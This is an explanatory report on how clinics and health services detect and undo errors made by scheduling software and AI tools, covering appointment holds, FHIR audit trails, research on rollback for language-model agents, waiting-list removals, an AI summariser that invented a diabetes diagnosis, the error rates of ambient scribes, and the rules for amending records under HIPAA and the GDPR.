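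The software could use the same mechanism for both. *Appointment $hold*, documentation from the health software vendor Medplum, gives a held appointment the status "pending" and its slot the status "busy-tentative" until somebody confirms or cancels. If the clinic's calendar had marked the 3 March slot "busy-tentative" at 10:05, the other patient could not have booked it at 10:25.

*Version history* means the software keeps the old entry instead of overwriting it. Staff can then recover the original date, time, clinician and type of visit, which they might otherwise have to piece together from a letter. Version history does not free the old slot if someone else has taken it.

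For effects outside the calendar, the clinic needs *compensating transactions*, new actions that offset something nobody can undo. The clinic can't unsend the text about 14 April, but it can send a correction. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, traces the idea to 1987 database research on the *saga*, a long job split into small steps, each paired with a step that compensates for it.

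For the hypothetical patient, the scheduler would go through the following steps:

1. Stop the letter confirming 14 April, which goes out at 17:00.
2. Book an extra slot on or near 3 March.
3. Release the 14 April slot.
4. Send a text with the correct date, stating that it replaces the earlier message.
5. Ask for a correction to the false note in the record.

The second and third steps must come in that order, because if the scheduler releases the 14 April appointment first and then finds no earlier slot, the patient may end up with no appointment.

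The scheduler can only compensate for effects they know about, so the clinic needs an *audit trail*. If the log includes the calendar change but omits the text message, nobody will know to send a correction. Staff can also search the log for other patients whose visits the agent moved in the same way.

### When a hold is worth its cost

A held slot may go unused, so a clinic should not hold every slot that a patient gives up. A hold pays when

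p × c × H > L

where *p* is the chance that the change is wrong, *c* is the share of errors that somebody catches during the hold, *H* is the harm from an error that nobody catches in time, and *L* is the expected loss from filling fewer slots. All values here are in units of one slot's value.

Suppose 2% of changes are wrong, the hold catches half of these, an uncaught error does as much harm as losing 20 slots, and each hold does as much harm as losing a tenth of a slot. Then p × c × H = 0.02 × 0.5 × 20 = 0.2, so on average a hold prevents twice as much harm as it causes. Over 1,000 changes, the hold catches 10 of the 20 errors, which prevents harm equal to 200 lost slots and causes harm equal to 100.

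If the other values stay the same, the hold is no longer worthwhile when H falls below 10. H would probably be below 10 for a routine check-up that could wait another month and above 10 for a post-operative visit. H should include only the harm that remains after the best later remedy. A clinic that can always add an extra appointment by giving up two slots, with no harm to the patient, has an H of about 2 and little need for holds.

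The value of c is the hardest to estimate, because the patient has to see the new date, realise that it is wrong and get through to somebody before the hold ends. The King's Fund's *The doctor will see you... two weeks ago* reports December 2025 polling in which 23% of people who had used the NHS in the past year had received an appointment invitation after the date had passed, and 18% had tried and failed to change or cancel an appointment. If the clinic sends its notice by post and c falls to 0.1, the benefit is 0.04 and the hold is no longer worthwhile.

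A longer hold catches more errors but leaves less time to fill the slot. The values of c and L below are invented, with p and H as before:

| Length of hold | c | L | Benefit (p × c × H) | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 2 hours | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 1 day | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 3 days | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.24 | −0.06 |

A 30-minute hold on the 3 March slot would have ended at 10:35, five minutes before the patient rang. A two-hour hold would have saved the slot, and a full-day hold gains almost nothing more. The loss from holding a slot would be higher if the appointment were in the next day or two.

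A clinic can text the patient both dates and end the hold early when the patient replies. This lowers L without lowering c. Someone still has to decide what happens if the patient never replies. For a post-operative visit, keeping the earlier date is the safer default.

### How an automated change looks in the record

Many health record systems exchange data through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard published by the organisation HL7. FHIR divides a record into units called resources. Three of them matter here: the Appointment itself, Provenance, which records where information came from, and AuditEvent, which logs what somebody or something did to it. After the voice agent's change at 10:05, a well-kept record might contain the following, in simplified form:

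| Resource | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Appointment, version 1 | Status "booked"; post-operative visit; 3 March |
| Appointment, version 2 | Status "booked"; post-operative visit; 14 April |
| Provenance | Target: version 2 of the appointment. Author: the voice agent, on behalf of the clinic. Time: 10:05. Reason: patient asked to reschedule. Source: recording of the call |
| AuditEvent | Action: U, for update. Time: 10:05. Outcome: success. Agent: the voice agent. Entities: the patient and the appointment |

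HL7 describes an AuditEvent as holding the who, what, where, when and why of an event. Its "agent" can be a person, an organisation, a device or software, so a clinic can log the voice agent under its own name. If the clinic gives the voice agent a receptionist's login instead, the log will attribute the voice agent's changes to the receptionist. IHE's *Basic Audit Log Patterns (BALP)* contains a worked example of an update, with the action code U, and IHE's *Audit Example of ITI-117 at recipient* has one for a new booking.

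Under HL7's guide to the life of a record entry, systems log every event as an AuditEvent, and also log a Provenance for events that create or update content. When a receptionist looks at the appointment without changing it, the system logs only an AuditEvent. IHE's scheduling specification also adds a field to the appointment to record the reason for its current status.

"Success" in the table means only that the database accepted the change, not that the change was right. The reason in the Provenance is also false, because the agent that supplied it had misunderstood the call. The recording is the only item in the table that can reveal the error, so a clinic that deletes recordings after a few days will be left with an account that is consistent but wrong.

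The old date remains available only if the server keeps earlier versions of the appointment record, which FHIR does not require. Some systems cancel the old appointment and create a new one instead of updating the existing entry. Staff then need a link between the two entries to see that they belong together.

A receptionist may not be able to see the log. According to an HL7 draft, access to AuditEvents would typically be limited to security, privacy and system administration. The booking screen therefore needs its own readable history, with lines such as "10:05, voice agent, moved from 3 March to 14 April", next to a link to the recording. Under the draft, servers would also generally refuse to alter or delete AuditEvents, which protects the log as evidence of who was at fault.

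When the scheduler books the extra slot, the system adds another appointment entry, another AuditEvent, and a Provenance naming the scheduler. It leaves the entries from 10:05 in place.

### Research on undo for language-model agents

In an early proposal called *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an agent's action than to check the plan in advance. Their software therefore lets the agent act first and lets the user undo the action afterwards. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be reliably undone, so for these the software limits the damage by restricting what the agent can access.

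GoEX has two ways to undo a change to a database. With *reversal*, the language model writes an undo command for each action, and the software tests the pair on a small artificial copy of the database. With *versioning*, the database keeps the change provisional until the user commits it or rolls it back. Versioning guarantees that the old state returns but slows the system down. Reversal lets other people keep working, but it relies on the model to write a correct undo command.

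The hypothetical case shows the weakness of reversal. The instruction "Move the visit back to 3 March" would pass a test on a copy of the calendar with no other patients in it, but fail in the real calendar at 10:40. A hold resembles versioning because it delays a change's consequences until somebody has had a chance to object. Patil and colleagues presented a design and open research questions but did not measure how often their undo worked.

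Later papers separate what an agent believes from what it has done. *Revisable by Design* treats the agent's beliefs as always reversible, because the software can cut the conversation back to an earlier point. It treats changes to the outside world as only partly reversible, depending on the action. *Task-State Governance* (2026) classes actions as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. Before a rollback, its system, TaskVM, shows the user which steps it would restore and marks the effects it cannot compensate for automatically. A booking screen could do the same for the hypothetical patient by showing "3 March slot: taken at 10:25", "text: already sent, correction available" and "letter: can still be stopped".

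Even the agent's beliefs are harder to reset than *Revisable by Design* suggests. Language models cache intermediate calculations so that they don't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every reply. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (2026) found that if the software cancels a step and deletes it from the transcript but keeps the cache, the cancelled step still affects what the model does. A voice agent could likewise drop the move to 14 April when the patient objects, then mention 14 April again a minute later. Resetting the cache along with the transcript fixes this.

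*ChronoMem* (2026) gives agents a version history for long-term memory, so that a user can ask in ordinary words to go back to an earlier state. It is not designed to undo effects on outside services, which would include a clinic's calendar. It could still help correct the false claim that the patient declined 3 March, if the agent had stored that claim in its own memory as well as in the health record.

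*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes an agent that can request a return to an earlier state while keeping a lesson about what went wrong. Its instructions are to do this when its actions repeat without progress or rest on an assumption it now judges to be wrong. This would not have helped on the first call, when the agent had no reason to doubt that it had done what the patient wanted.

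*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback (undoing a change) in only 27 of 435 works, or 6%. Some of these works only revert an agent's stored facts, and the survey describes undoing an outside effect, such as a payment, as rarer still. A clinic should therefore not assume that a vendor's agent can undo its own bookings. It can check by having the agent move a test appointment, booking a second test patient into the old slot, and then asking the agent to undo the move.

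### Vanished bookings and closed requests

Patients in England have described appointments that disappear. *AI- CA Views* (Pennell, 2026), a presentation for a citizens' assembly, quotes feedback that Healthwatch reviewed in 2025. One patient needed several attempts to book through the surgery's "AI IT", then turned up to find "Not a trace of my appt" and had to book again. Another had to request GP appointments through WhatsApp, where none of the options let them explain what they needed. The patient wrote, "They automatically close the request as actioned". Pennell also cites Healthwatch Hertfordshire on WhatsApp AI receptionists that lose or close requests.

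The presentation gives no numbers and no reply from the surgeries, so these accounts show that such failures happen but not how often. The cause is also unclear. The vanished booking might never have reached the calendar, like the phantom bookings that Hippocratic AI counted. The software might have put it in another patient's record, or somebody might have cancelled it later. An audit trail would show which of these happened. This matters because if the booking never reached the calendar, there is no entry to restore. In that case, the surgery can only offer the patient a new appointment, ideally no later than one they could have had when they first tried.

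A request closed by mistake is easier to repair if the surgery reopens it with its original time, so the patient keeps their place in the queue. But someone has to notice the mistake first, which is unlikely because staff have no reason to check requests marked "actioned". Before closing a request, the software could instead notify the patient and wait a day in case they object.

It is also unclear how much AI was involved. A WhatsApp service with a fixed list of options could be a plain menu, even if patients or vendors call it AI.

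### Removal from a waiting list

The largest known removals involve much simpler automation than a language model. Hospitals in England regularly *validate* their waiting lists by asking patients whether they still need care. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Hospitals*, hospitals should contact patients after 12 weeks of waiting. The message may come by app, email, text or letter.

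Hospitals differ in how they treat patients who don't reply to a waiting list review. Frimley Health's *Outpatient waiting list reviews* says that the trust will contact patients every three months and may discharge them to their GP if it doesn't hear from them, so a patient who misses a text can lose their place. York Hospitals' *Waiting list review* says that patients can stay on the list without replying. York's rule presumably leaves more people on the list who no longer need to be there. Frimley says that it loses about 7,000 appointments a month because patients no longer need them or do not attend.

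North Cumbria Integrated Care makes further checks before removing patients from its waiting list. Patients need to reply only if they no longer want to be seen. Staff then ring them to confirm, and the clinical team normally reviews their records before anyone removes them. These steps confirm the patient's decision and delay the removal, and they add one phone call for each patient who wants to leave.

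Nobody has published how many patients lost their place on a waiting list because they did not answer. The ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* gives 14,460,885 removals from English waiting lists between April and November 2025. Of these, 2,069,189 (14.3%) were "unreported", meaning that hospitals had not reported them as completed pathways. That category includes removals through validation, but also missed first appointments and referrals to a hospital that does not carry out the procedure.

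Paul reported for the radio station LBC, in *NHS 'removing patients from waiting lists'*, that hospitals removed more than 250,000 patients in January 2026, some for not answering texts, and received £33 for each patient removed this way. *Waiting times*, from the blog Trust the Evidence, which is critical of the policy, puts the payments at £18.8 million for about 567,000 removals between April and September 2025. NHS England told LBC that attributing the shorter lists to removals would be "completely misleading", and that the unreported share had fallen from 17% in 2019. Both sides could be right about the totals without knowing how many removals were mistakes, and a hospital paid for each removal has little reason to look for them.

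The same gap exists in Ireland, where the health service sends patients letters. According to the Connaught Telegraph's *Row as thousands of Mayo patients removed from hospital waiting lists* (2026), the politician Paul Lawless counted almost 100,000 removals in 2024 and 77,000 so far in 2026. He asked how many were wrong, but the newspaper gave no figure.

A related dispute concerns patient registers at English GP practices. Pye (2026), in *Stop list GP cleansing until impact is independently reviewed, say doctors*, reports nearly 830,000 removals since November 2025 under a programme aimed at people who may have moved away. Taylor, in *Open letter to Dr Amanda Doyle OBE*, asks NHS England for a quick way to reverse mistakes and for the number of removed patients who later register again. That number would be a rough minimum for mistaken removals, and hospitals could publish the equivalent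 for their waiting lists.

Sometimes the patient is never sent a message. HSSIB, which investigates patient safety in England, examined the national electronic referral service in *Electronic referrals for ongoing care* (2026). The service removes a referral from a hospital's worklist after 180 days without action, because long worklists could slow the system down. HSSIB found that referrals had disappeared this way before the patients had appointments, without the hospitals knowing. Patients are unlikely to notice either. *It shouldn't be this hard* (2026), by the Royal College of General Practitioners and the Patients Association, cites polling in which 17% of UK patients had not known whether a referral was lost and 26% had chased one up themselves.

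A timer's errors are easier to find than a language model's. The timer treats every referral alike, so if the service keeps a log, one search can list everyone who passed 180 days without an appointment. The voice agent's mistake depends on how one caller phrased one question, so someone would have to compare call recordings with appointment changes to find others like it.

### How patients got their places back

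The clearest accounts of patients being reinstated come from the Public Services Ombudsman for Wales, who investigates complaints about public bodies. In these cases health boards made the errors, with no sign that AI was involved, but a patient removed by software would need the same remedy.

A health board removed a man from its ear, nose and throat waiting list for not getting in touch, although he had emailed it as its letter advised. The Public Services Ombudsman for Wales (2026) got the board to apologise, explain what had gone wrong and confirm in writing that he was back in the position he would have held. Another board cancelled a patient's appointment itself and then took him off the list. The Ombudsman obtained an apology and the same reinstatement for him (Public Services Ombudsman for Wales, 2026).

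A patient who is promised their place back on a waiting list may later find that they are not on it. The Public Services Ombudsman for Wales (2025) settled a complaint from a woman whom Betsi Cadwaladr University Health Board had removed from the waiting list for a knee replacement without telling her. The board agreed to put her back in the same place. She appears to be Joanne Roberts, whose case Price describes in *Woman still waiting for knee surgery despite Ombudsman intervention*. The board wrote to Roberts that her position would be "protected", but when she rang months later, staff told her that she was "not on anybody's list currently". A patient in her situation needs written confirmation of which list they are on, their original start date and who is responsible, as well as a way to check these details later.

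Putting a patient back on a waiting list without counting the time already waited can also hide the delay in official figures. The Public Services Ombudsman for Wales' *The investigation of a complaint against Cwm Taf Morgannwg University Health Board* (2025) concerns Mr B, who joined the urgent list for hip surgery in November 2021. The board removed him in July 2023 without telling him or his GP, and its records contain no reason for the removal. Welsh rules require boards to inform both and to keep a full audit trail of the communication. The board put him back on the list in January 2025, after 18 months off it, and he had surgery that May. He had waited 42 months, but the official figures will show a wait of five months. The board agreed to pay him £2,250 and to audit its lists for other patients in the same position.

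The correction to Mr W's waiting time came too late to help him. According to the Public Services Ombudsman for Wales' *The investigation of a complaint against Swansea Bay University Health Board (202407678)* (2025), he had been waiting for a knee replacement since August 2019 when the board wrongly reset his waiting time in October 2023. He learned of the reset only after he complained, when the board counted his wait as 60 weeks and he counted 276. The board accepted that without the reset he would have had his operation by March 2024. By March 2025, his condition had worsened so much that surgeons no longer thought he could recover well from surgery.

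The Swansea board says it now tracks patients it removes from the list and treats those who return according to their original date. The ombudsman also asked for an independent audit to find other patients with wrongly reset clocks, since an earlier internal audit had missed Mr W's case. Mansfield reports in *Special report issued over health board’s waiting list failings* that the board was due to complete the independent audit by February 2026 and still had not. Until it does, any other affected patients may not know they have reason to complain, because nobody has told them.

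## Correcting a health record that software got wrong

An extra slot near 3 March gets the hypothetical patient's wound examined on time, but the record still has a note that the patient declined the earlier date. The next scheduler who reads that note may assume the patient doesn't mind waiting, so the clinic also owes the patient an amendment to the record.

### Why records keep their mistakes

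Health organisations rarely delete an entry, even when everyone agrees it is false, because someone may already have acted on it. NHS England's *Amending patient and service user records* tells staff to keep the original readable, since a clinician may later need it to justify a decision. If the clinic deleted the note about the declined date, anyone investigating why the visit moved back six weeks would be missing part of the explanation. In paper records, staff put a single line through the error, initial it and write the correct information. In electronic systems, the audit trail keeps the earlier wording.

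People describe several different acts as correcting a record. In the hypothetical case, each would leave something different for the next reader:

| Act | What the next reader finds |
|---|---|
| Deletion | No note at all |
| Correction | "Patient rang only to check the time", with the old wording struck through or stored as an earlier version |
| Annotation | "Patient declined 3 March", followed by a staff comment that this is inaccurate and nobody should rely on it |
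| Statement of disagreement | "Patient declined 3 March", followed by the patient's own words: "I never asked to move it" |

A statement of disagreement leaves the reader to decide whom to believe, because the clinic has not accepted that it was wrong. The hypothetical patient should get a correction, since the recording of the call shows that the record is wrong.

An annotation may be enough to correct a sentence that people read, but not a diagnosis code, because software that searches for patients with diabetes finds the code and ignores the annotation. Staff also have to change the code's status. FHIR, the exchange standard described earlier, has the status "entered-in-error" for this purpose.

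NHS England advises keeping a diagnosis that doctors later ruled out as it stands, because it accurately records what they thought at the time. When a patient challenges an entry, records staff should ask the professional who made it whether the evidence available then justified it. This check works poorly for entries that software wrote. Nobody at the clinic judged that the patient had declined 3 March, so staff have to check the recording instead.

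The order of a patient's requests can also matter. NHS England warns that once a patient has requested a copy of a whole record, amending or deleting it would be a criminal offence. Asking for the copy first therefore secures evidence of the false entry but may delay the correction. If the error is dangerous, such as a missing allergy, it makes more sense to ask for the correction first, because the old wording should be kept anyway.

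### The false diabetes summary

In 2025, a healthy man in his mid-twenties in London received a letter inviting him to diabetic eye screening, a yearly check for people with diabetes, although he did not have diabetes. Nolan (2025) reported his case in Fortune, in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*.

He briefly worried that he had the disease without knowing it, then decided that the letter was an administrative mistake. The next day he had a routine blood test, and the nurse questioned the diagnosis. They looked through his history and found AI-generated summaries. He then requested his full record and traced the diabetes diagnosis to an entry marked "generated by Annie AI". Annie, a tool from the British company Anima Health, summarises incoming documents for general practices and suggests codes.

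The entry dated from around the time the patient went to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but it did not mention the tonsillitis. It described chest pain and shortness of breath from "likely angina due to coronary artery disease", and Type 2 diabetes diagnosed late the previous year. He had neither condition. The entry also included a list of medicines with doses. The document listed its source as a "Health Hospital" at "456 Care Road" in "Health City", with an invented postcode.

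Dr Matthew Noble, an NHS representative speaking for the practice, called the incident a "one-off case of human error". He said a medical summariser, the member of staff who condenses incoming documents for the record, had noticed the mistake and started to correct it, but was distracted and "inadvertently saved the original version". Noble also said that Anima only suggests codes and a summary, and that a person reviews every document before filing it.

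Anima Health did not answer Fortune's questions. More than two years earlier, its *Release notes v1.3.12* (2023) had warned users that Annie might produce false information, especially when it had little to work with. If a patient wrote only "medicine", for example, the summary might add that the patient wanted to discuss side effects. That warning concerned patients' requests, not hospital letters. The "Health Hospital" address looks like filler that a language model might produce from a blank or unreadable document, but nobody has published the cause.

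Noble's account is plausible but incomplete. The summariser's slip explains how the false diagnoses got into the record, but the software had written them. Another NHS worker told Nolan that such human errors are "fairly inevitable" when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries. The interface also seems to have let the summariser save the original draft after starting to correct it. If starting an edit had blocked that, the distraction would have left the task unfinished without adding a false diagnosis to the record.

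The patient discovered the error only because patients recorded as diabetic are invited to screening. Fortune does not mention a letter about the false heart disease diagnosis, which could have stayed in the record until an ambulance crew or a surgeon read it. Fortune also does not report whether the practice corrected the entry or told the screening service about the error.

### How often AI-written notes are wrong

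Most research on errors of this kind concerns *ambient scribes*, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Scribes work from more material than Annie, which summarises letters, so their error rates may not apply to it. The research still shows what kinds of mistake staff have to look for.

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) had physicians at the University of California, Davis, check AI-drafted notes from their own clinics in mid-2024. Of 356 drafts, 18% left out something the physician would have included, 11.5% contained something nobody had discussed, and 9.3% misused something somebody had said. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had an error that could cause serious harm if left in, such as a false statement that the patient had diabetes. The physicians had volunteered for the pilot and judged each draft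 mostly from memory, usually on the same day.

A newer audit, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), used recordings and transcripts of 142 consultations to test three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. Some consultations used actors or scripts, and none came from live clinics. AI models proposed 13,678 possible errors, and other model runs then tried to refute the more important ones. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes, and many of the surviving errors concerned allergies and medicines. Two of the products recorded what patients said on the telephone as findings from a physical examination.

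Some of these errors would be rarer in a clinic, because the scribes had no patient record from which to take names and dates. Excluding invented identities and dates, the rate falls to 24.8%. In a blind check, a physician on the team confirmed 20 of 21 errors, and an independent clinician confirmed all 12 they reviewed.

The physician on the team also thought that all nine rejected errors in the same check were real, which suggests that the count is too low. When Fox and colleagues kept the model and the evidence the same but replaced the strict instruction with a lenient one, the share of possible errors that the model confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes counted as having an error. Physicians at Davis found some problem in 32% of drafts, which is close to 31.3%, but this may be a coincidence because the two figures measure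 different things.

The unit of counting matters too. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites an evaluation of nearly 13,000 sentences with a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. These rates sound much lower than one note in three. But if errors fell at random, a 30-sentence note would have this chance of containing at least one hallucination:

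1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 36%

Errors probably cluster in difficult consultations, so a smaller share of notes would be affected than if errors were spread evenly. Fox and colleagues calculate the omission rate as a share of sentences in the transcript and the hallucination rate as a share of sentences in the note. A transcript is usually much longer than the note, so the ratio of omissions to hallucinations is probably higher than the ratio of the two rates.

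Omissions were common in other tests too. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products in primary care and found omissions in all of them. Omissions were rarer in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, which simulated medication histories with a scribe that could also see. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 items wrong, and only 10 of those were omissions. One of the other errors recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies.

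Doctors make mistakes in their own notes too. In a vendor's comparison that Fox and colleagues describe, reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of the notes physicians wrote for the same visits. A clinic deciding whether to buy an AI scribe should compare the scribe's notes with those its doctors write now.

### What reviewers catch

Vendors and health services rely on a person to check AI-written text before it enters the record. At Davis, physicians left 14.9% of the 960 drafts with editing data unchanged. If the drafts checked for errors were typical of all 7,545 in the pilot, about 400 contained a potentially serious error. If physicians left those drafts unchanged at the same rate, about 60 entered the record unedited. The number of drafts that entered the record with such an error could be smaller, because physicians presumably edit bad drafts more, or larger, because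 a physician who fixes one sentence may miss the error in the next.

British GPs report similar differences in practice. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 GPs who use these tools, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of the documentation. 41% corrected nearly all of the documentation, and 16% corrected a tenth or less. About half considered the errors minor or insignificant. The survey covers only errors that GPs noticed.

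Planted errors give a better measure because the researchers know how many there are. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. The physicians' task was different from signing a clinical note, so the figure is only a rough guide. The review *For the record* reports a much more encouraging result, a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes made by speech recognition.

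The type of text may explain part of the difference. Speech recognition often produces a word that makes no sense in its sentence, so readers notice it. Maxim Topaz, a researcher at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner that ambient scribes tend to fill gaps with "plausible-sounding language". Errors in such language are harder to notice, and automation bias makes readers even more likely to miss them.

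A second AI model can check the draft, but it can miss omissions because a missing fact leaves no text for it to question. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested whether a checking model would score a note lower after one fact was added, altered or removed. Guessing would give a result of 0.5. Eight versions of the checker scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when a fact was added or altered, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when one was removed.

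Detection improved when the software first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive method still found only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the intact ones. The note about the declined date is an addition rather than an omission, so a checker with the call transcript would have a better chance of catching it.

### The American procedure

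When reviewers miss an error, the patient is often the only person left who can recognise it. In the United States, the privacy rule under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, gives patients a right to ask for an amendment. The rule applies to most healthcare providers and to health insurers. The steps are in section 164.526 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Amendment of protected health information* (2020):

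1. The patient asks for the amendment. The provider may require a written request with a reason, but only if it has told patients so in advance.
2. The provider has 60 days to act. It can take up to 30 more, once, if it explains the delay in writing and gives a completion date.
3. If it agrees, it identifies the affected records and attaches the amendment or a link to it. It tells the patient and asks whom else to inform.
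4. It makes reasonable efforts to notify the people the patient names, as well as anyone it knows to hold the information who might rely on it to the patient's detriment.
5. If it refuses, it gives its reason in plain language and explains how to disagree and how to complain.
6. The patient can then submit a statement of disagreement. The provider may write a rebuttal but must send the patient a copy.
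7. The provider links the request, refusal, statement and any rebuttal to the record. When it later discloses the disputed information, it includes these papers or an accurate summary.

A patient who doesn't write a statement of disagreement can still ask the provider to include the correction request and the refusal with future disclosures. If the patient doesn't ask, the provider doesn't have to tell anyone who receives the data about the dispute.

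A provider can refuse a correction request if it finds that the information is accurate and complete, that another organisation created it, that it falls outside the records the rule covers, or that the patient has no right to inspect it. The provider cannot refuse because another organisation created the information if that organisation can no longer act on the request.

These deadlines are too long when an error affects an upcoming appointment. If the hypothetical patient asked for the amendment on 20 February, the clinic would have until 21 April, a week after the wrongly scheduled visit. The patient should ask the scheduler to correct the note during the call about the date, and use the formal procedure if that fails.

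The rule also lets the provider judge the accuracy of its own records. When a provider refuses access to a record on certain grounds, the patient can have a licensed health professional who took no part in the refusal review it, but Section 164.526 gives no such review when the provider refuses an amendment. The patient can write a statement and complain to the provider or the federal government, but the false entry may stay in the record in the meantime.

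Record software needs a way to attach all these papers. A federal certification requirement, *§ 170.315 (d)(4) Amendments*, covers this for both accepted and refused requests, although vendors need only attest that their software complies. ONC, which sets the certification requirements, proposed removing this one in its *HTI-5 Proposed Rule* (2026), along with those for tamper-resistant logs and audit reports. Clinics would still have to follow HIPAA, but they could no longer assume that certified software could attach the papers.

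### Which notes and recordings the right covers

The American right to correct a health record applies only to a *designated record set*. *HHS issues HIPAA guidance on protected health information* (Gammon and Gogna, 2025) describes this as including medical or claims records used to make decisions about the patient. A scheduling note or AI summary is not excluded merely because a receptionist or a program wrote it.

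The note about the declined date probably qualifies, because staff would use it to decide how soon to see the patient. A summary that a scheduler reads before choosing a date probably qualifies for the same reason. A clinic that called the note administrative rather than medical would have to explain why it affects when a surgeon examines a wound.

It is harder to tell whether call recordings belong to the designated record set. HHS, the federal health department, says in 2002 guidance that providers need not record conversations or keep the tapes after transcribing them. A recording may still belong to the set if the organisation keeps it and uses it to make decisions about the person. In HHS's example, an insurer's advice-line tapes fall outside the set if the insurer keeps them only to review customer service.

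Voice agents blur this distinction. The clinic in the hypothetical case may say that it keeps recordings only for quality checks, but the agent moved the visit based on what was said in the call. That is a strong argument for including at least the transcript, and also the recording if the clinic consults it to settle the dispute. The answer remains uncertain because HHS wrote its guidance long before software could act on a call. The patient wants to hear the recording, not amend it, and the guidance doesn't stop the clinic from deleting it early.

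### Rectification in Britain and the European Union

European patients rely on data protection law instead. Article 16 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which exists in EU and UK versions, gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected without undue delay and incomplete data completed, including by adding a statement. The right applies to personal data in general, so a patient does not have to show that anyone used a call transcript to make a decision. The GDPR's separate rules on automated decisions concern the move to 14 April, not the accuracy of the note.

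| | HIPAA | UK GDPR and NHS guidance |
|---|---|---|
| How the patient asks | In writing and with a reason, if the provider requires it | In writing or by speaking to staff |
| Time to make an agreed change | 60 days, with one extension of up to 30 | As soon as practicable, and within one month |
| If the organisation refuses | Statement of disagreement; complaint to the provider or HHS | Entry recording the disagreement; complaint to the organisation, then the Information Commissioner; court |
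| Who hears of a correction | People the patient names, and known holders who might rely on the error to the patient's detriment | Every recipient of the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort |

The last British entry comes from Article 19 of the GDPR, which also entitles patients to ask who received their data. This would help the man with the false diabetes diagnosis, who otherwise has to guess which services received the diagnosis.

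Patients in Britain have a right to accurate data, but they can't have a record changed simply because they disagree with it. If a clinician maintains that a diagnosis was correct, NHS England says the organisation should not normally change it, though the patient can have the disagreement recorded. Deferring to the clinician makes sense for a contested diagnosis, but it doesn't justify keeping a disputed claim about a phone call when the clinic could listen to the recording.

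### How often patients ask

Very few patients use the formal procedure. *Patient-initiated electronic health record amendment requests* (Hanauer, Preib and colleagues, 2014) covers the request forms that the University of Michigan's hospitals and clinics had on file from March 2006 to December 2012. There were 205 forms from a population of about 1.1 million patients, or roughly one for every 5,400, although the archive was incomplete before July 2008. The forms came from 181 patients and contained 818 separate requests.

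Clinicians approved about half of patients' requests to change their records. They agreed to 58.6% of requests about missing information and 49.7% of those about incorrect information, but only 27.8% of those to remove valid information. They refused 13 of 14 requests to remove valid information about drug-seeking behaviour. One patient successfully challenged a diagnosis of "fibrocystic breast cancer" in her notes, when she had fibrocystic breast disease, which is not cancer.

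Patients had to contact the records department for a form, and many had probably never seen their notes, so a low number of requests does not mean that records were accurate. Requests became easier to settle once patients could see simple facts online or on a printed summary. Clinicians granted 35 of the 36 requests that arose this way.

Patients report many more errors when somebody asks them to look. For The Record, a magazine for records managers, describes a pilot in which the American provider Geisinger invited patients to check their medication lists before a visit. Of those who returned the form, 89% asked for a change, and pharmacists accepted 67% of the updates. People with nothing to correct may not have replied, so the 89% is probably too high for patients in general. Even so, differences in accuracy alone cannot explain such a large contrast with Michigan.

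Many patients also say they want to report errors. In *Patients' Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors*, 61.1% of 445 respondents would want to tell their health professionals about an error, and 3.6% would do nothing. Patients who ask for a correction can find it hard to get one. One patient in *Users' Experiences With Online Access to Electronic Health Records* asked a therapist to remove a description and "did not even get a response".

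Staff may disagree about where a correction request should go. In *Provider and information technology operations staff perspectives*, clinicians suggested that patients send corrections through the online portal, while technical staff wanted the records office involved. All of them said a clinician has to approve changes to medical data. A note about a declined date could go uncorrected, since a clinician may see it as the scheduler's responsibility and a scheduler may lack permission to change it.

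None of these figures separates entries that software wrote from those that people wrote. *Requests for Amending Medical Records*, from the doctors' insurer MICA, says practices now handle more requests because American patients can read their notes more easily. Hospitals could learn a lot by recording whether software wrote each disputed entry, and how many requests to correct such entries they grant.

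### How one false note becomes several

Even a successful amendment may correct only one copy. The Doctors Company's *Requests to Amend a Medical or Dental Record* describes a patient who told a practitioner he had about five alcoholic drinks a week, but the practitioner wrote down five a day. Other practitioners received copies and referred to his "daily" drinking until he worked out where the claim came from.

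People also draw new conclusions from a record, and these remain after somebody corrects the original entry. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Requests for EHR Corrections* (2020) describes an intern who saw amitriptyline on a medication list and added depression to the patient's problem list. The patient had taken the drug for nerve pain. Other doctors might then avoid medicines unsuitable for people with depression.

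Software can also pass on people's errors. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated visits containing 20 interpreter errors. One scribe carried 11 into the note and the other 12. They did worst when the interpreter misreported what the patient said, with one repeating 8 of those 10 errors and the other all 10. Presumably the scribes could check the interpretation against the clinician's original words but could make less use of the patient's. Similarly, a scribe that reads an old note can't check it against the original conversation, because it has only the note.

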